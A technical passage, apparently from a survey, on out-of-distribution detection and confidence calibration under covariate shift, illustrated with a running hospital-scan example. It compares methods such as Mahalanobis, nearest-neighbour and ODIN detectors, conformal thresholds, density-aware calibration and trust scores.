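Penso attributes the poor calibration to the weights. In one of the nine transfers, he sorted the source images by how much they resembled the target, according to the source/target classifier, and divided them into fifths. The network was about equally accurate on every fifth, and less accurate on the target. Giving target-like images more weight therefore could not reveal the drop in accuracy, and the fitted temperatures were too low. They averaged about 1.5 for the two weighting methods, while the best value according to the target labels was 2.9.

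The identity at the start of this section requires $P(Y \mid X)$ to be the same in source and target for whatever representation of the input the weights use, and an internal feature layer may not satisfy this. If the scanner network's features no longer recorded which machine took a scan, the source/target classifier could not tell source from target, every weight would be 1, and the estimated accuracy at the new hospital would stay at 91.5%. Some adaptation methods train features so that source and target look alike, which makes this failure more likely.

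Penso's own alternative still needs unlabelled target inputs. It first estimates the network's overall accuracy on the target. One way is to find the confidence threshold below which the share of source predictions equals the source error rate, and take the share of target predictions below that threshold as the target error rate. The method then multiplies the source accuracy in each confidence bin by the ratio of overall target accuracy to overall source accuracy, and picks the temperature that brings the network's confidence on the target closest to the results. With CDAN+E on Office-Home, this reduced the average calibration error to 7.9%, against 5.2% for temperature scaling with target labels. The method assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. That was roughly true in the transfer for which Penso plots it, but it would be false at the new hospital, where the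 classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of scan.

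## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs instead

Density ratios, matched averages and consistency losses all require a sample of target inputs. The argument for detection is that some inputs will always arrive before anyone has sampled them. The new hospital's first scan of the third kind arrives with no similar scans to learn from, and a developer who had prepared for that machine would still be unprepared for the next one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object to the simplest remedy, adding OOD images to the training set, because there can be infinitely many kinds of them. A detector instead models familiar inputs from source data, which are plentiful, and treats anything that doesn't fit as a reason to abstain.

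Abstaining also depends on fewer assumptions than correcting. A reweighted classifier is wrong if the density ratio is wrong or if $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, whereas a flag only passes the scan to a radiologist. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) also gives a medical example, in which a diagnosis model classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a person, so nobody looks for the errors.

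### Three scores

Flagging inputs where the estimated source density $p(x)$ is low is the obvious way to detect unfamiliar ones, but it can fail badly with images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, may give higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Most detectors therefore use the outputs or internal features of a trained classifier.

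The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the classifier's own confidence. With $z_1,\dots,z_C$ for the logits,

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and a low value counts as unfamiliar. The score can be a poor measure of confidence and still work as a detector, because detection only needs OOD inputs to score lower than source inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of MNIST digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still, so the AUROC was 90%. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as less familiar than a random source input, and 50% is chance. The baseline reached 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, but only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which are close to newspapers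 in style.

Softmax confidence has a structural weakness. It grows as an input moves away from the boundary between classes, even if the input is also moving away from all the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in feature space instead. The steps are:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the feature vector $f(x)$ from the layer before the output.
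2. Compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the vectors in each class.
3. Compute one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which describes how much the features normally vary around their class mean in each direction.
4. For a new input, find the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which is the distance in units of that normal variation:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

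This is the squared distance, and the score in the paper is its negative. The justification is that if the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. A softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues found that classifying by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax output.

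Suppose the scanner network has two features. Healthy scans centre on $(0,0)$ and diseased ones on $(4,0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The classifier ignores the second feature because the classes differ only in the first. A scan at $(2,0)$ is halfway between the classes, so the classifier's confidence is 50%, and the scan's squared Mahalanobis distance from either class mean is 4. A scan at $(4,3)$ gets 99.97% confidence, as a typical diseased scan does, but it is six standard deviations from the diseased mean in the second feature, for a squared distance of 36. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of familiar scans lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from their class mean. The Mahalanobis score would therefore flag the unfamiliar scan and accept the ambiguous one, while the softmax score would do the reverse.

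*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = f(x)/\|f(x)\|$, and measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training point:

$$r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|.$$

An input at a large distance counts as unfamiliar. The same kind of distance can also be used to lower a model's confidence instead of triggering a flag. The choice of $k$, the number of neighbours, affects which inputs look unfamiliar. If 100 of 1,000 source scans are portable and the rest are standard, then with $k=50$, all of a new portable scan's neighbours can be portable, and it can look familiar. With $k=200$, at least 100 of its neighbours must be standard scans, so it may look unfamiliar.

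### Setting the threshold on source data

A developer can set the threshold for any of these scores without target data, by scoring source inputs and choosing the value that 95% of them pass. For nearest neighbours, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the rule of sorting the $n$ reference distances in ascending order and flagging any input whose distance exceeds the one in position $n(1-\alpha)$. For 1,000 scans and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 950th distance. It is safer to set the threshold with scans that the network did not train on. Networks tend to fit their training data more tightly than new data, and when they do, a threshold based on training scans would flag more than 5% of new scans from the source distribution.

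Conformal p-values turn this rule into a guarantee for finite samples. Let $s$ be a score that is higher for stranger inputs, and let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the scores of held-out source inputs. The p-value of a new input is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If the new input comes from the source distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, as in conformal prediction. So $\Pr(p(X) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$, and a detector that flags inputs with $p \le 0.05$ raises false alarms on at most 5% of source inputs. This bound holds for any score and any network. With fewer than 19 held-out scans, no p-value can be as low as 0.05, so the detector never flags anything. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The false alarm rate for a particular set varies around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points if $n=1{,}000$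 and about 2 points if $n=100$.

A 5% false alarm rate can mean most flags are false. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, 20 of them are OOD, and the detector catches all 20. It also flags about 49 of the 980 familiar scans, so about 71% of its flags are false alarms. Because p-values have a common scale, the hospital can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for many simultaneous tests, to the whole day's scans. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, but the detector will miss more OOD scans because the threshold is stricter.

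None of this limits how many OOD scans the detector misses. A detector that ignored the scan and drew a random number would have the same 5% false alarm rate but catch only 5% of OOD scans. How many a real detector catches depends on the scores it gives OOD scans, which we can't determine from source data. Learnability theorems set formal limits on the detection rate any detector can guarantee.

### What the threshold achieves at the new hospital

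Portable scans make up 10% of the source in the scanner example. A threshold that flags at most 5% of source scans can therefore flag at most half of the portable ones. The softmax score could come close to that limit, because the classifier's confidence is about 80% on portable scans and 97% on standard ones. Suppose it flags half of the portable scans, regardless of whether the classifier reads them correctly. Of every 100 scans at the new hospital, it keeps 40 standard and 30 portable ones, and accuracy on those is

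$$\frac{40 \times 0.95 + 30 \times 0.60}{40 + 30} = \frac{56}{70} = 0.80.$$

Accuracy rises from 74% on all scans to 80% on the unflagged ones, and staff have to read the other 30 in every 100. The 5% limit applied only to the source mix, so the detector now flags six times as many scans as its developer planned. The classifier would have read 18 of those 30 correctly.

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao object to this kind of waste, arguing that a detector should reject exactly the inputs that the classifier in use would get wrong. A score that singled out the misread portable scans would flag only 4% of the source, well within the limit. At the new hospital, it would leave 76 scans, and the classifier would read 74 of them correctly, an accuracy of 97%. No detector is that good, but they found that the simple softmax baseline often beat newer methods at catching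 misclassified images, whether familiar or covariate-shifted.

The benefit can be larger for the third kind of scan. Suppose these scans show a condition that the classifier has no label for and make up 10% of the new hospital's scans, with the rest in the usual 40:60 mix. If the detector flags all of them and half of the portable scans, accuracy on the scans it keeps is 80%, compared with 69% if it still flags half of the portable scans but none of the third kind. The source data and the threshold are the same in both cases.

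### Detectors tuned on OOD images

In practice, several well-known detectors relied on more than a threshold set on source data. Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000, far above the values that suit calibration. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that this brings the softmax score close to a direct comparison of the logits. The probabilities become nearly equal, so they are useless as confidence estimates but can still rank inputs. ODIN also shifts each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise the score more for source images than for OOD ones.

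Both changes have a setting to choose. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the combination that missed the fewest OOD images. They then tested ODIN on the rest of the same dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the source and cropped images from TinyImageNet as OOD data, the miss rate fell from 34.7% for the softmax baseline to 4.3%, at a threshold that kept 95% of source images. (The baseline's AUROC in that test was 95.3%, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many OOD images.) Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared unimportant. But *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the search produced a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. Someone deploying the detector would not know which one to use.

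Lee and colleagues criticised ODIN for this, since OOD examples are often unavailable in advance, but they did the same for their main results. Their full method adds a pixel shift like ODIN's and combines distances from several layers. They set the shift and the layer weights on a validation set that included images from the OOD dataset under test. They also reported results with those images replaced by adversarial ones, which are source images altered to fool the classifier. The figures below are the percentages of OOD images detected with a ResNet at a threshold that keeps 95% of source images. LSUN is a collection of scene images, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

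| Source | OOD data | Softmax baseline | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, adversarial tuning | Mahalanobis, OOD tuning | Mahalanobis, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
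| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that their method keeps its performance without OOD images. That is fair for two of the CIFAR-10 rows, but with CIFAR-100 the method lost between 21 and 50 percentage points, and ODIN fell below the baseline on SVHN. Without the pixel shift or the extra layers, the Mahalanobis distance has neither of these settings to tune. With CIFAR-10 as the source, it caught 54.5% of SVHN images, well above the baseline's 32.5% but far below the 96.4% in the table.

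### Training on outliers

In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, the usual form of the loss for a classifier with $C$ classes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[-\log \hat p_Y(X)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim O}\Bigl[-\tfrac1C \textstyle\sum_c \log \hat p_c(X')\Bigr],$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, $O$ is the collection of outliers and $\lambda$ sets their importance. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier, which is the lowest possible softmax score. Hendrycks and colleagues found large improvements on kinds of anomaly that were absent from training.

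But *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method struggles when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. On MVTec-AD, a set of manufacturing images, random natural images were not very informative as outliers, which supports the doubt about training a scan reader on holiday photographs.

### What benchmarks allow

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the worst of these practices. They note that earlier papers had used test samples to choose settings. They also note that in the first version of their own benchmark, the training outliers shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The revised rules still allow OOD images for training and tuning, but only if their classes differ from those in the test.

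This is an improvement, but it doesn't make detection source-only. When the source is ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they come from TinyImageNet, which is also a test set. A developer can't learn the test classes from the tuning images but could still fit the detector to the way the collection's images look. Even the nearest-neighbour detector, whose threshold needs only source data, requires a choice of $k$. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, tried 11 values of $k$ between 1 and 1,000.

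Papers also define one standard measure, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", in different ways. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of source inputs. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so they mean the share of source inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Setting the threshold this second way requires OOD data.

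The OpenOOD benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version, which counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as familiar. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, so flagging it is an error. Zhang and colleagues found this version a significant challenge for every method they tried. Under its rules, flagging the new hospital's portable scans would also be an error, no matter how often the classifier misread them.

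### Results from 2026

Detectors with no settings to tune have become more competitive. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares its method, RAS, with earlier ones that edit a network's last layer of features before computing a score. One of these, SCALE, multiplies the features by a factor that depends on a percentile, which developers tune on held-out OOD data. RAS sorts the features of each source input by size and averages the sorted lists into a reference profile. For a new input, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. The network then computes its logits $z_c$ from the edited features, and the detector computes the energy score, $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$.

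The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for three networks with ImageNet as the source.

| Network | Energy score alone | SCALE, with tuning | RAS, without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

SCALE performs best on ResNet-50, the oldest of the three networks. On the two newer ones, features can be negative, which breaks the ratio that SCALE relies on, and tuning doesn't fix this. These results support the claim that detectors can work from source data alone, although a detector with an AUROC in the eighties can still miss many unfamiliar inputs.

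The results of a September 2026 test are much less favourable. Most benchmarks take their OOD images from other collections, so a detector can succeed by detecting a difference in style. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for OOD images inside ImageNet's own validation set, among 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using a model's description, a reverse image search and similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 of the images showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One of these, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a kind of fish.

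Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The best of these combinations missed 64.4% of the out-of-distribution images. It paired a linear classifier on top of DINOv3-7B, a large pre-trained vision model, with a recent variant of the Mahalanobis score. For ResNet-50, even the best detector missed 80.2%. The researchers also tested models that match images with text, and no combination of model and detector in the whole study missed fewer than 51%.

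These images are unusually hard, since the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled each of them. More than half belong to a class closely related to the one on their original label, such as a different breed or a similar species. The results show that success on images from other collections may not carry over to new classes that look like the old ones, though not that detectors miss most OOD images in general. A new disease could easily be such a class.

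### Testing a batch instead of an input

A detector that evaluates one scan at a time can't detect a change in the mix of scans. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD only if nearly all of its mass lies where the source has almost none. By that definition, the new hospital's 40:60 mix is not OOD. A batch test instead compares a set of target inputs with source inputs and checks whether both could have come from the same distribution.

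If the staff know that the type of scanner matters, ten scans are enough to detect the shift. A test that raises an alarm at four or more portable scans would do so 1.3% of the time under the source mix and 94.5% of the time at the new hospital. To detect a smaller shift, from 10% to 15% portable scans, with 80% probability at a 5% false alarm rate, the staff would need about 250 scans.

With raw images, the test has to find the relevant difference by itself. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) presents a method for this called the Detectron, which trains a small group of new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the source data and disagree with it on the batch. Disagreement stays low if the batch resembles the source, because the two training objectives then conflict, but the new classifiers can disagree freely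 if the source data do not determine how to classify the batch. Ginsberg repeated the procedure 100 times on batches of unseen source inputs and set the threshold at the number of disagreements that 95% of the runs stayed below.

The test case was CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images for the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With batches of 50 images and a 5% false alarm rate, the Detectron detected the shift 83% of the time. Ginsberg reports that it also beat earlier tests with as few as ten inputs. The method is meant to detect shifts that could harm the classifier and ignore harmless ones, such as blacked-out corners on MNIST digits. It is sensitive to how long the new classifiers train, because with too much training they learn to disagree on everything, including source data.

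An alarm from a batch test applies to the whole system. It can give a hospital reason to stop using a classifier or retrain it, but it doesn't identify which scans to hand to a radiologist. A batch test also requires a target sample, so it loses the detectors' main advantage, which is that they work without one. A hospital that had collected 50 scans for such a test could use them to estimate its share of portable scans to within about seven percentage points (one standard error) and begin reweighting the classifier.

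## The case for correcting confidence by distance, using source data alone

A detector reduces an input's distance from the source data to a yes or a no. A scan just inside the threshold keeps the classifier's full confidence, and a scan just outside it goes to a radiologist. Other methods use the distance itself to lower the confidence, slightly where training data are sparse and heavily where there are none. The new hospital would then get an answer for its first scan, with a confidence that reflects how few similar scans the classifier had trained on.

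Nobody knows the target distribution before deployment, but once an input arrives, a developer with the source data can compute how far the input lies from that data. The developer can also learn from held-out source data how accuracy falls with distance, because even a source sample contains some unusual inputs. The developer can then use both to correct the model's confidence on a single input, without a density ratio or a batch of target inputs.

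### A separate temperature for each input

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, call their version density-aware calibration (DAC). In place of a single temperature for all inputs, DAC divides the logits by a number that depends on the input:

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0 \text{ for } l \ge 1,$$

where $s_l(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training example in layer $l$ of the network. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the same kind of distance, usually from one layer only. The steps are:

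1. Run the training data through the network and store the feature vectors from several layers, each scaled to length 1.
2. For each held-out source input, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in each of those layers.
3. Choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between the softmax probabilities and the true labels, counting the true class as 1 and every other class as 0.
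4. At deployment, compute $S(x)$ for the new input and divide its logits by it.

As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted class stays the same. With two classes, a logit margin of 3 gives 95% confidence at $S=1$ and 82% at $S=2$.

In the scanner example, suppose there is one layer, and that standard scans lie at a distance of 0.2 from their $k$-th neighbour and portable scans at 0.6. The classifier reports 97% confidence on standard scans, where its accuracy is 95%, and 80% on portable scans, where its accuracy is 60%. Correcting these takes temperatures of 1.18 and 3.42 respectively, and the fit can produce both with $S(x) = 0.06 + 5.6\,s(x)$. Confidence then matches accuracy on each kind of scan, so the calibration error is zero at the new hospital and under any other mix of the two. Weighted temperature scaling left an error of 0.082 at the new hospital, even with a target sample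 and exact weights.

This works only because the portable scans lie farther from their neighbours. If both kinds of scan were at the same distance, $S(x)$ would be the same for both, and DAC would be ordinary temperature scaling. If the portable scans were closer to their neighbours, for instance in a tight cluster, a good fit would need a negative weight, which Tomani and colleagues rule out because it would raise confidence in outliers. The method therefore assumes that confidence does not rise with distance, and uses the source data to determine how steeply it falls.

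The hospital also has to keep the feature vectors for as long as it uses the classifier. For ImageNet, Tomani and colleagues searched only 1% of the training images, about 12,800, with $k=10$. They took this setting from research on nearest-neighbour detection and found that DAC helped at every value of $k$ they tried, from 1 to 200.

### DAC on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on twelve image classifiers. They fitted it on clean images, 5,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 12,500 for ImageNet. They then applied 18 kinds of corruption to the test images, including noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. The figures below are expected calibration errors in per cent, averaged over the corruptions and over severities from 0 (clean) to 5.

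| Network | Source | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-100 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| BiT-M | ImageNet | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

Across all twelve networks, the average error is 18.1% without calibration, 7.3% with temperature scaling, and 6.1% with temperature scaling and DAC together. Most of the improvement comes from the single temperature, although it was also fitted to clean images. For DenseNet121, DAC made almost no difference. The average squared error of the probabilities is the same to four decimal places with and without it, as it would be if the fit had given distance almost no weight.

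Tomani and colleagues also paired DAC with four other calibration methods. Of the 60 pairings of a network with a method, 59 improved, though a few by only hundredths of a percentage point. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with DIA, a method that learns a flexible function for rescaling the logits. Its error rose from 11.02% to 15.01%. In some pairings, calibration on clean images worsened by around half a percentage point.

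These results are evidence that a relation between distance and error can carry over from clean images to damaged ones. But blur and noise are a favourable test, because they remove details the classifier needs and also move the features away from those of clean images, so distance and error rise together. DAC helped much less with new classes. When Tomani and colleagues used the confidence of DenseNet169 to separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of 200 other kinds of object, adding DAC to temperature scaling raised the AUROC only from 84.9% to 85.5%.

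No choice of weights can bring confidence down to zero on new classes either, even though the classifier has no chance of being right on them. As $S(x)$ grows, each class's probability approaches $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so confidence can't fall below $1/C$. A scan classifier with two classes will report at least 50% confidence on a disease it has no label for.

The networks tested are also old, dating from 2020 or earlier. The most modern of them, the vision transformer ViT-B, gained the least from temperature scaling with DAC. Temperature scaling alone made its calibration worse, and adding DAC only brought it back to about its original level. A more flexible version of temperature scaling, which blends the rescaled probabilities with the original and uniform ones, did lower its calibration error to 3.34% when combined with DAC.

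### Norms and angles

Two methods from 2021 look for signs of unfamiliarity in the last layer of the network, so they need no stored training data. The logit of class $c$ is a product:

$$z_c = \|f(x)\|\,\|w_c\|\cos\phi_c,$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$, and $\phi_c$ is the angle between them. The norm $\|f(x)\|$, which is the length of the feature vector, multiplies every logit equally. It therefore acts as an inverse temperature and can't change the predicted class.

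Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, attribute overconfidence under shift to the norm, or length, of a network's feature vectors. Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by lengthening all their feature vectors. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the feature norms of noisy images stayed close to those of clean images throughout training, although the angles of the two groups moved apart. Confidence on the noisy images therefore stayed too high.

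Their remedy, geometric sensitivity decomposition, gives the network another way to reduce the loss:

$$z_c = \frac{\|f(x)\| + b}{a}\,\|w_c\|\cos\phi_c.$$

The offset $b$ can absorb the part of the norm that all training images share, which leaves $\|f(x)\|$ free to vary from image to image. $a$ does something similar for the angles. In Geometric ODIN, the later of the two methods, Tian and colleagues replace the fixed $a$ and $b$ with functions of the input. A single linear layer computes each function, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ positive.

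In their account, the norm registers covariate shift and the angle registers new classes. A blurred dog should activate the network more weakly than a sharp one and so have a shorter feature vector. A fox should point less clearly towards any one class. The score for the angle is the largest value of $\|w_c\|\cos\phi_c$ minus the average over classes, and its product with the norm gives a combined score:

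$$U(x) = \max_c\, u_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c u_c, \qquad u_c = \|f(x)\|\,\|w_c\|\cos\phi_c.$$

For a softmax over the values $u_c$, this score measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the predicted one lies between $U - \ln C$ and $U$.

The results only partly show this split between the norm and the angle. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the norm detected images with the most severe motion blur with an AUROC of 72.7%, compared with 81.4% for the angle. With Geometric ODIN, the norm reached 91.3% and the angle 82.2%. Tian and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how closely their names resembled those of CIFAR-10. The angle detected nine of the groups better than the norm did, but the norm's AUROC was also around 90% for most groups. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the two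 shifts almost always occur together in images, since heavy noise also makes the class ambiguous.

To calibrate the classifier after training, the developer freezes the rest of the network and adjusts only the two layers that produce $a$ and $b$, using labelled validation images. Suppose there are two classes, with weight vectors of length 1 pointing in opposite directions. The feature vector $f(x)$ has a norm of 1 for a familiar scan and 0.25 for a blurred one, and in both cases it points in the same direction as one of the weight vectors. With $a=1$, the logit margin is $2(\|f(x)\| + b)$. If $b$ is 2.5 after training, the margins are 7 and 5.5, and the classifier is over 99% confident in both scans. If 95% of familiar scans are classified correctly, calibration lowers $b$ to 0.5. Confidence then falls to 95% for the familiar scan and 82% for the blurred one. The developer used no blurred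 scans in calibration, so the 82% comes entirely from the form of the equation.

Tian and colleagues do not report using shifted images to train or calibrate Geometric ODIN, and the method adds no settings that need tuning on such images. This supports the claim that its calibration uses source data alone. The detection score is harder to choose without knowing the shift. With CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the combined score had an AUROC of 71.4%, compared with 79.7% for the angle alone and 80.7% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary network. With SVHN as OOD data, the combined score did better than the angle alone, at 95.8% compared with 88.7%. The earlier method also uses a constant of 0.1 in a formula that shrinks small norms further. The stated reason for this value is that it worked well on every model tested, and those tests included corrupted images.

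The next table gives the calibration errors reported with Geometric ODIN, in per cent, for one type of network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 1.5 | 14.8 | 3.5 | 17.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Geometric sensitivity decomposition | 0.8 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Geometric ODIN | 0.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

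The two geometric methods roughly halved the error on corrupted images, but it is less clear that the newer one, Geometric ODIN, is better than the earlier one under shift. The table uses the version of the earlier method that sets $b$ by gradient descent. Another version, which searches for the $b$ with the lowest calibration error on validation data, had errors of 6.7% and 8.1% on corrupted images in its own paper, slightly lower than those of Geometric ODIN.

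### Trust scores

Distance to the training data as a whole doesn't use the training labels. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare distances to different classes instead. They first remove the most isolated training examples from each class, since these may be outliers or mislabelled. The trust score is then

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}.$$

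A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the one the classifier chose.

In the two-feature scan classifier from the discussion of Mahalanobis distance, healthy scans are centred on $(0,0)$ and diseased ones on $(4,0)$. If we measure the ordinary distance to each centre, a scan at $(1,0)$ that the classifier calls healthy has a trust score of $3/1 = 3$, and an ambiguous one at $(2,0)$ has a score of 1. The unfamiliar scan at $(4,3)$ has a score of $5/3 \approx 1.67$, and one much farther out at $(4,30)$ has a score of 1.01. Since the centres are 4 apart, the score can't exceed $1 + 4/d$ at a distance $d$ from the predicted class's centre. Confident predictions far from all training data therefore get scores near 1, as ambiguous scans do. A score near 1 is a warning in both cases, but a radiologist can't tell from it whether the scan is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

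Jiang and colleagues prove that with enough data and well-separated classes, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given the inputs, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that this does not guarantee that the score predicts mistakes. If portable scans were so blurred that even the best possible classifier misread 40% of them, a high trust score would not protect against those errors. In their experiments on inputs with few or moderately many features, the score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. High-dimensional inputs were harder, and the result depended on which layer was used to compute the distances.

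Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, use the score to decide how large a prediction set should be. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. At the old hospital, 90% coverage could consist of 93% on standard scans and 63% on portable ones. At the new hospital, the same sets would cover only

$$0.4 \times 0.93 + 0.6 \times 0.63 = 0.75$$

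of the true labels. Sets that covered 90% of each kind would still cover 90% after the mix changed, without any sample from the new hospital. Nobody can guarantee useful coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the distribution, so Kaur and colleagues aim for the right coverage at each combination of confidence and trust score. They fit a threshold that varies with both, using labelled calibration data.

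With ImageNet test images grouped by confidence and trust score, the method reduced the average gap between a group's coverage and 90% from 6.35 to 4.37 percentage points. The method uses both variables, so it should do well on this measure. Grouping by confidence and by the true label's rank among the classifier's guesses is a harder test, and there the gap fell from 33.1 to 23.7 points. But the average prediction set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. A simpler version, with a separate threshold for each group, had almost the same gap on the harder test (23.8 points) with an average of 7.2 labels per set.

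The prediction sets did not always grow so much. On a version of the scene dataset Places365 with very unequal class sizes, the first gap fell from 5.55 to 1.72 points and the sets became smaller. On clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, coverage for the worst-served skin type rose only from 86% to 87%, while the sets grew from 27.3 to 30.2 labels. The guarantee does not hold for a shifted target, where equal coverage across groups helps only if coverage within each group stays the same.

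### Distances in language models

A language model's training set is usually too large to search, and most users don't have access to it. Some recent methods therefore measure distance from a smaller reference set. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on short factual questions. The reference set contains answers already marked as right or wrong. For each token, or piece of text, that the model generates, the method combines measurements from the model's layers into a feature vector. It then computes the token's Mahalanobis distances from the correct examples and from the incorrect ones. A calibrator trained on these two distances and the model's original confidence corrects the confidence for each token, and the method combines the corrected values into a score for the whole answer.

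This changes the original argument, because the distances now show whether the model's internal state resembles its state in earlier successes or failures, rather than where training data are sparse. That may be more useful for predicting errors, but it requires labelled answers, and a reference set of short factual questions may not represent errors on other tasks.

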